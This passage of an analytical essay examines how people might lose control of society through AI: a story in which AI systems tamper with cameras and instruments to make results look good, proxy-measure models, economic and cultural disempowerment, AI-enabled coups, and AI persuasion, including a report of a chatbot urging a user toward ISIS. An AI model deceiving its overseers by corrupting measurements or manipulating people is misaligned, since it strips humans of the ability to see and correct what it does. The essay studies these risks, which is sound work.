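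The last stage of the story couldn't happen if nobody could tamper with the cameras and other instruments. The AI systems in the story act to make things look good, and people have already trained them to avoid any disaster that would show up on camera. Killing people would make their results look worse, so they would have no reason to do it. They might still neglect whatever the cameras can't record, as the clinic neglected its hidden work. People could lose influence this way too, but more slowly, so they would have longer to notice.

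The deceit at the end of the story therefore targets instruments more than public debate. A journalist could report the satellite data accurately, and readers could discuss it honestly, even though the data was wrong. Ordinary defenses against propaganda, such as fact-checking and a free press, wouldn't help much, because fact-checkers would be using the same satellites.

One commenter asked why an AI inspector wouldn't expose the plan and collect a reward. Christiano replied that people would train some systems to explain risks, so the plan could not look clearly bad even after someone had pointed out all the catches. It might depend on complicated interactions among computer systems, or on new AI systems that people could judge only by predictions of their behavior. He acknowledged that this was one way the story was more pessimistic than his usual expectations.

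The deceit therefore works because people cannot judge what AI systems do, even when nobody deceives them. In a later talk, Christiano described how this comprehension gap could open. AI systems may have seen far more data about their field than any person has, there are many of them, and they think quickly. Today, people often have to understand a job quite well to put an AI system to work on it, but AI could take over that step too.

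Another commenter thought the 2021 story would read much the same with "complex financial product" in place of "AI", and compared it to the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks and investors had relied on credit ratings to buy large amounts of mortgage securities that few of them could evaluate. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities given a top rating by the agency Moody's in 2006 were later downgraded.

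Fraud contributed to the crisis, but many people who sold, rated and bought the securities seem to have believed in them. A free press and open markets didn't reveal the danger in time. The crisis ended differently from Christiano's story because borrowers stopped paying and banks couldn't hide the missing money for long, which gave people a reliable sign that they had misunderstood the securities.

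### The clinic with a better measure

The example of the clinic can show how deceit and a lack of understanding combine. The health ministry measured only √x, the value of the clinic's visible work, and missed √y, the value of its hidden work. Suppose the budget is still 10 but the ministry improves its measure to

√x + w√y,

where w is the share of the hidden work's value that the ministry can see. If w is 1, the ministry sees everything, and if w is 0, it sees only the visible work. A clinic that maximizes this measure spends w² units on hidden work for every unit it spends on visible work.

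| w | Visible work x | Hidden work y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

A ministry that sees half of the hidden work's value (w = 0.5) loses only 5 percent of the true value. Most of the loss comes as w approaches zero. Raising w from 0 to 0.1 adds more value than raising it from 0.5 to 1, so even a poor view of the hidden work is useful.

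Deceit lowers w because the ministry doesn't learn about the hidden work. A comprehension gap also lowers w, because the ministry can't use accurate reports it doesn't understand. Suppose the clinic's reports reveal half of what matters and the ministry understands half of what they reveal. Then w is 0.25 and the true value is 3.83. If the clinic stops hiding work, w rises to 0.5 and the true value to 4.24, a gain of 0.41.

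Now suppose the ministry understands only a tenth of what the reports reveal. Full honesty would raise w from 0.05 to 0.1 and the value from 3.32 to 3.46, a gain of only 0.14. In this example, honesty is worth almost three times as much to the ministry that understands more.

Deceit can also do damage that a comprehension gap can't, because deceiving people costs money. Suppose the ministry sees none of the hidden work, but the clinic can pay for a publicity campaign that raises its score exactly as visible work does. The clinic would spend 5 units on visible work and 5 on publicity, producing a true value of 2.24, compared with 3.16 if it couldn't fool the ministry. So the loss can happen without manipulation, but manipulation can make it worse.

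The example leaves out power and competition. However badly the clinic performs, the ministry can still replace its managers or change the measure. The clinic can't buy the ministry's building, lobby its minister or take over its computers, and no rival ministry gains an advantage by asking fewer questions. The example shows how honest people can get bad results from a proxy, but not how they could lose the ability to correct them.

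### Losing influence through the economy and the state

Jan Kulveit and colleagues explain how people might lose that ability in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could fill all these roles, institutions could neglect people without harming themselves.

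A government funded by income tax loses money when its citizens are ill, badly educated or on strike. If taxes on AI profits fund it instead, it no longer loses money in these cases and has less reason to care what citizens want. Nobody needs to deceive the citizens for this to happen. They might understand why the government ignores them and still have nothing left to bargain with.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Their argument goes further than the 2021 story. Christiano said that every machine in that story is misaligned, and denied that it was about helpful machines whose interactions produced a bad result.

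Governments could also drop human judgment because it is slow. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this might happen without malice. Once automated systems allocate resources quickly, institutions see human deliberation as an expensive delay and remove it.

For example, a planning office might read 200 letters a week from residents. If AI then helps 20,000 residents write accurate, well-argued letters about a new road, the office can't read them all, so it has another AI system summarize them and soon lets that system propose decisions too. Officials no longer read any of the letters, even though everyone involved has been honest and residents can express their opinions more easily than before.

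*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes this kind of overload, in which AI makes actions so easy that they overwhelm systems designed for the amount of input people produce. It also cites evidence that groups of AI agents can reach substantially different decisions when only the order of their interactions changes. This shows that a group's behavior doesn't follow simply from the behavior of its members, but it doesn't show that groups of well-aligned systems would tend to push people aside.

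In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson is not convinced by the economic part of the argument. He accepts that people would no longer earn wages, but says some would still own companies and other capital, and AI could invest their money for them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, or governments could tax the wages at more than 50 percent. He expects wealth to become very concentrated among people rather than pass to AI systems.

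A defender of the paper replied that property and tax both depend on the state. If the state stops serving people, it may not protect their investments or pay them what it collects. Losing savings is also much more serious for someone who can't go back to work. People may also receive money in name without controlling it, just as Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs although the king doesn't decide how to spend the revenue.

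Another commenter pointed out that kings didn't lose their powers quietly. The English executed Charles I and overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave up power knowing what could happen if they refused. The commenter thought the closest equivalent would be AI systems seizing some countries by force and other countries then surrendering. The tax office example shows that formal ownership doesn't guarantee control, but it does little to support the idea that control is usually lost without a fight.

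### What culture adds

The cultural part of the argument is the closest to manipulation. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to produce much of what people read, watch and talk about, and some of this material might exploit psychological weaknesses. Such material could also make it harder for people to cooperate and resist the economic and political pressures.

Culture could turn against people's interests even without deceit. In the past, a culture that persuaded people to stop working or have no children would have weakened the society that adopted it. If AI did the work, such a culture could spread without harming the economy. A song, an entertaining companion or a philosophy in favor of rule by machines could help spread such a culture, even if none of them contained a false statement.

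Davidson agrees that this would remove an old limit on culture, but thinks people would still influence culture as customers. People who chose harmful material would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who did well. The defender answers that culture largely determines what customers want. On social media, for instance, anonymous writers with almost no money can influence some of the world's richest people.

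A more hopeful commenter pointed out that the French court read Voltaire, although he attacked its privileges, because few of its defenders were as witty. AI might make wit so easy to produce that it would no longer give one side an advantage. If groups that favored human control paid for only 1 percent of AI-made culture, they might still produce something as entertaining as the other 99 percent, and people might prefer it because it was on their side.

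Nobody has good evidence about which of these effects would be stronger. The cultural argument explains why people might stop wanting to keep control, which the arguments about the economy and the state leave out because they only cover why people might be unable to. Banning deceptive messages would help with only part of the cultural problem, since people can talk each other into giving up control without lying.

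### Would people put up with it?

Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides toward disempowerment without much resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that this is unlikely. He finds that their account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In both accounts, harm in one part of society adds to harm in another but never provokes people to push back.

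People have often pushed back. English textile workers destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded limits on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks workers displaced by AI may be better at organizing than earlier workers because many are highly skilled.

He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger social protection than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls both the economy and public debate. This counts against Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that people would lose power globally and permanently.

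Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an abrupt social change caused by the *expectation* of extremely advanced AI. He compares such effects to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. With AI, the expectation could instead prevent what people fear, because if enough of them believed they were about to lose control, they might restrict AI first.

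This is a good argument against a smooth decline, but weaker evidence that people would end up in control. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had only short-lived effects, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. He also thinks society might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts it.

People who resist also need something to bargain with. Hollywood writers could disrupt production by striking because studios still needed their scripts. People whose work AI had already replaced could not do this. Some would still have votes, savings or the ability to riot, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that an AI-enhanced security apparatus could suppress a revolt.

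Jedlička's argument also makes communication more important, because people can resist only if they notice what is happening, agree on who is responsible and organize. If resistance is the main safeguard against the slow failure, manipulation that kept people divided could do enormous damage. Without manipulation, the outcome would depend on whether people resisted while they still had the power to.

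### Competition among people who understand

Even people who fully understand the danger may keep going because stopping would put them behind their rivals. In an online debate about gradual disempowerment, a defender of the argument imagined two teams of people and AI systems. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives. The defender expected Team A to win and its people to lose control.

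A critic answered that Team B would lose almost nothing if alignment were solved, because its AI could compete just as hard and let people decide later what to do with the resources it gained. Keeping people alive would take a very small share of what a very advanced economy could produce. The critic also questioned the assumption that only one team survives.

The critic agreed that without a solution to alignment, caution could hurt a team's chances. Suppose Team B is equally likely to be at any point from three months behind Team A to three months ahead, and whoever finishes first takes everything. Team B would normally win half the time. If it stops for a month to make its AI safer, it wins only if it was more than a month ahead, so its chance of winning falls to one third. If that month of work has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, Team B has a one in six chance of winning with AI it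 can control. Everyone on Team B could understand these odds and still have no better option.

The disagreement depends partly on what it means to be in charge. People may lose little competitive advantage by deciding how to use the final winnings, but they would lose much more by reviewing every important decision along the way. The defender predicted that AI could soon simulate a human meeting in seconds, so an organization that waited hours or weeks for a real one would lose. People could then keep the right to give final orders while understanding less and less about the choices they were approving.

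Sharma and colleagues describe how distorted judgment could add to this pressure. People who work with AI could win customers by being faster or more capable than people working alone, even if their results no longer reflect human values. Competition would then spread their way of working, even if customers knew what they were getting.

### Could they agree to stop?

Davidson's main objection to the idea that everyone could lose control is that the people in charge would see it coming and cooperate to prevent it. Only a few countries, notably the United States and China, and relatively few companies lead in AI. If alignment were solved, their leaders could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Christiano took a similar view of his own story. When someone asked whether AI negotiators could broker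 an international agreement to stop until people understood the technology better, he said this might be the easiest way to avoid the failure.

An invented example shows when repeated dealings make an agreement stable. Two countries agree to keep people in charge of their AI systems. Each gains 3 points in every round while both keep the agreement. A country that secretly breaks it gains 5 points a round until the other finds out. After that, both abandon the agreement and gain 1 point a round. If cheating takes k rounds to discover, honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

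δᵏ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

Here δ is the value a country places on each round relative to the one before. If it values each round 90 percent as much as the previous one, it does better by cheating only if the other country takes seven or more rounds to discover it. An agreement can therefore fail because neither country can check on the other quickly enough, even if both understand the danger and tell each other about everything except their cheating. The agreement would be even less stable if cheating for a few rounds gave one country a permanent advantage.

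Honest instruments would make such agreements much easier, but they may be difficult to build. Davidson gives an example when he argues against his own position. To find out whether another country's AI will keep its promises, an AI inspector might have to examine all of that AI's training data and code. The other country would refuse until it had verified that the inspector wouldn't pass on its secrets, and verifying the inspector raises the same problem.

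He also suggests why leaders might fail to cooperate even if an agreement were possible. Hundreds of officials, owners and executives might have to consent, and some would despise each other. Leaders might not care much who controls the distant future if they expected to live comfortably anyway, and they might adopt beliefs that justified what they were already doing. David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, has also pointed out that everyone can want an agreement and still disagree about how to divide the benefits.

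Davidson found this counterargument more convincing than he had expected. But he still guessed that if alignment were solved, all humans losing power was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If power became that concentrated, a few people would still control society's direction, and everyone else could lose control of it without being deceived.

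## Whether manipulation alone would be enough

Even if developers solve intent alignment, so that every AI system tries to do what its operators want, people could still lose control of society's direction, mainly by manipulating each other. Many operators will want other people to agree with them. A president's staff might use AI to win elections, a company to defeat a regulation, and a church to keep its members.

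If the president's staff out-persuade everyone else, control passes to them. Human intentions still steer society, but only those of a few people. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) counts control by a small unelected group as a bad future even if everyone is materially well off. This failure differs from the one in the 2019 story, in which nobody's intentions prevail. A small group might also take power without changing anyone's mind. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) discusses leaders who seize power using AI systems loyal only to them, a risk that could be comparable to misalignment.

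Humans would lose control of society's direction entirely only if the persuaders lost it too. This could happen even with obedient AI, because an attacker who can't corrupt a president's AI can still try to change what the president wants. The president and the staff read the news and talk to assistants like everyone else. If everyone's aims came from whichever messages spread best, nobody would have chosen where society was going, even though each AI was carrying out its operator's wishes.

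### From better arguments to fixed beliefs

Wei Dai's "memetic warfare" is the most extreme version of this. A meme, in the original sense, is an idea that spreads from person to person. Dai imagined a system that produces the arguments most likely to convince a target audience of any conclusion, even a moral one. Joining a discussion would then put people's values at risk. The damage would become permanent if people lost the ability to reason their way back, or if they had AI lock in whatever they believed by then.

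The first step has largely happened. Chatbots have argued assigned positions on hundreds of political issues, and developers' safeguards don't reliably stop them from arguing for much more harmful ones. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to talk a user into joining ISIS when prompted to. But the measured effects of persuasion fall far short of taking over someone's values. Conversations move opinions by some points on a 100-point scale, and most of that shift fades within months.

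In *Persuasion Tools*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) quotes Dai's warning but doubts that the world will go insane. He expects persuasion tools to improve gradually, and somewhat faster than the defenses against them. These tools include news feeds, chatbots and "coaches" that tell a user what to say next to win someone over. Because large movements have more money and data to build such tools, and the tools improve with use, Kokotajlo expects a rapid shift to fewer, stronger and more unified ideologies. A society like that would be worse at solving problems, including misaligned AI, and might pass the point where it could still prevent a catastrophe.

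In this account, persuasion does damage mostly by stopping people from preventing some other harm. Kokotajlo gave a 5 percent chance that persuasion matters more than alignment. His assumption that access to persuasion tools will be uneven has some support, since nearly all the AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms came from one party's side. It is much less clear that better tools make a movement grow.

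Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, explains how weak persuasion might still add up. Barnes thought the main limit on persuasion was the time a persuader could spend with each person. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do, and AI companions and assistants could spend that much time with everyone. The AIs wouldn't have to change a belief permanently if people trusted them over other sources and came back before the effect wore off.

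Developers could also train for this cheaply. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour to have 30 million ten-minute conversations and report their opinions after each one.

The later steps concern ideologies more than individuals. Today, followers drift away, and children often don't believe what their parents do, which gives better ideas a chance. If AI kept followers loyal, the ideologies that spread most aggressively would gain influence, true or not. Parents who feared other people's AI would let their children see only approved material. Barnes thought this could end in stable authoritarian rule or in isolated groups that can't cooperate. There is probably a point of no return, after which whoever controls the persuasive systems can also take over any attempt to check whether AI is truthful.

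An invented example shows why loyalty could matter more than recruitment. Each year a movement recruits a fixed share of outsiders and loses a fixed share of its members. Its size settles where the two flows balance, at

recruitment rate / (recruitment rate + leaving rate).

| Outsiders recruited each year | Members leaving each year | Eventual share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 9% |
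| 4% | 20% | 17% |
| 2% | 2% | 50% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 80% |

Doubling recruitment would take the movement from 9 to 17 percent. An AI companion that cut departures from 20 to 2 percent would take the movement to 50 percent without any increase in recruitment. Nearly all the experiments on AI persuasion measure something like recruitment, so they could miss an effect on departures.

However, the change would be slow. In the third row, the movement takes about 17 years to get halfway from 9 percent to 50, which is a long time if AI is transforming the economy. Some loyalties also have little room to grow. Barnes cites a figure that about 5 percent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. She took this as a sign that persuasion is hard, but it also means the parties already keep almost all their supporters.

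Barnes guessed there was a 30 percent chance that influential companion bots would be possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and gave the same figure for assistants. She guessed 15 percent for an AI that could quickly win the trust of someone who had been warned about it. She called these numbers "very made-up". Overall, she thought persuasion was perhaps a tenth as large a threat as ordinary alignment failure, though about a quarter of the scenarios resembling alignment failure might involve large-scale persuasion.

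Persuading a population also differs from controlling what particular people do. A critic of another scenario, in which a superintelligent AI runs a persuasion campaign, saw a good deal of research on nudging large groups but no evidence that AI could get chosen individuals to take specific actions. Someone who wanted to take over a government this way would also need to control individuals, because a shift in public opinion doesn't make a particular general or judge cooperate.

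### Whether alignment would solve it

Dai thought the 2019 essay had left out several dangers, including memetic warfare. Christiano treated some of the others, such as the economies of scale that AI-run businesses might have, as factors that would make a failure of intent alignment worse. He considered memetic warfare a separate problem, though he added that aligned AI might help people deal with it. Dai saw memetic warfare as an extreme case of getting what you measure, and would have classed it as a factor that worsens alignment failure and economies of scale as a separate problem. He also asked whether the category should affect what anyone does.

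Christiano was right that an AI that tries to win Bob's vote for a campaigner who wants it is aligned. But Dai was also right that the campaigner has an advantage, because votes are easier to measure than Bob's understanding.

Solving intent alignment would reduce that advantage by giving Bob an assistant that tries to inform him. But it wouldn't stop the campaigner, and Bob would still have to get the assistant and use it. Barnes came to think her analysis had focused too much on whether dangerous persuasion would arrive before misaligned AI. She wrote that the bigger risks may come after people solve alignment in a narrow sense but still don't know how to keep persuasion from distorting their thinking about what they value. The answer to Dai's question is therefore yes. If memetic warfare is a separate problem, it needs separate work, such as setting standards for truthful AI or banning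 manipulative products.

### Separating deliberation from competition

In 2021 Christiano described intent alignment as one step toward a broader goal he called decoupling deliberation from competition. Deliberation is people working out what they want, alone and together. Competition includes business, election campaigns, advertising and war, and it pushes people to adopt whatever beliefs help them win.

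Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the future. They could stop competing until they have settled their differences, but then they would also have to halt any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. Christiano suggested that each of them let an aligned AI do the competing. The AIs would earn money and keep Alice and Bob safe while the two took as long as they needed to decide how to use it.

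Persuasion is the hardest part of this plan, as Christiano recognized. Alice and Bob need to talk to learn from each other, but talking also lets them manipulate each other. They could think separately for a long time, but one of them might come back intending to exploit the other. They could also agree not to manipulate each other, preferably before either knows who will end up stronger, since the stronger one will have less reason to agree.

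Such an agreement would need a workable definition of manipulation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) considers a broad definition of AI deception that covers any output that is false or leads to false beliefs, whatever the system intended. This definition would cover an invented statistic but not the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, who creates no false beliefs. A stricter rule against selecting evidence would cover the prosecutor, but also almost everyone who argues for a position.

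A commenter raised a different problem. In a strange enough situation, Alice might not know what she wants her AI to do, and the AI might be unable to work it out. She would then have to deliberate during the competition, which the plan was supposed to let her avoid.

Competition also does some good, because a community with badly mistaken beliefs usually loses money and influence to others. If an AI protected its share, the community could keep both indefinitely. Dai suspected that people reason as well as they do largely because of this competitive pressure. He thought modern standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread mostly through conquest and economic rivalry, and that societies without such pressure can quickly lose those standards. Christiano also found it a little frightening to give up this check, but he saw little evidence of widespread, permanent decline.

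Dai expected people to lose more than half of the future's potential value by failing to deliberate well. Christiano guessed about 20 percent, half of it from mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid. Both figures are guesses, but Christiano's matches the top of the range he gave that year for the damage from failing to align AI. He thought most of the avoidable loss would come from people locking in a bad view too early, and he favored restricting some of the binding commitments that AI could make possible.

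### Rival persuaders and general distrust

Competing persuaders might cancel each other out, leaving beliefs roughly where they were. They might even make beliefs more accurate, if every side has equally good software for making arguments and the correct side has better material. Kokotajlo thought this possible but unlikely, because two decades of the internet and big data didn't seem to have had that effect. He allowed that it might work in areas where people can set the rules of debate. The experiments with conspiracy theories support this, since a rule requiring accuracy gave true claims an advantage.

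Even when rival movements cancel out each other's recruitment, each can still keep its hold on its own members. Suppose two movements each recruit 2 percent of uncommitted people every year, and people who leave become uncommitted again. If each movement loses 20 percent of its members a year, 83 percent of the population ends up uncommitted. If AI helps both movements cut their losses to 2 percent, only a third of the population ends up uncommitted. Neither movement has gained on the other, but far fewer people are still open to argument. A commenter on *Persuasion Tools* similarly argued that the number of ideologies might stay about the same while each became harder to leave. Kokotajlo agreed that he might have been wrong to emphasize the number.

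People may also protect themselves by becoming harder to persuade. Barnes thought evolution had probably favored people who could resist manipulation, which would leave strangers few easy ways to control them. The LessWrong user Benquo suggested that most people may already treat arguments as a danger. Without a filter they trust, they would ignore clever reasoning and judge whether the speaker seems friendly by signs of group membership that are hard to fake. This defense against manipulators is reasonable and would make Dai's scenario much less likely.

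The same defense also blocks honest warnings. Suppose a city's residents receive 100 warnings a year about failing institutions, and 80 of them are true, so they have good reason to take each one seriously. Then AI makes false warnings easy to produce, and 400 false ones arrive that look just like the rest. Now only 16 percent are true, and residents who act only on warnings that are more likely true than false will ignore all 500. They believe none of the false warnings, but they also no longer respond to the 80 real problems.

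The commenter who thought ideologies might become harder to leave compared this to the Covid pandemic, when some people refused masks and vaccines partly because they didn't trust public health advice. Distrust, like manipulation, is most damaging when other people have to accept that a harm is real. Small groups whose members know each other could still reason well together, but they would struggle to convince outsiders of what they had learned.

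People who distrust strangers may also trust their own AI too much. Forethought, a research organization, warns that people could become attached to an early, flawed system and refuse to switch to a better one. It also warns that they could rely on a system without being able to tell that its answers aren't reliably true. Some might end up in information bubbles, where an AI filters almost everything they learn. If that AI missed a danger, outside warnings would probably not reach them.
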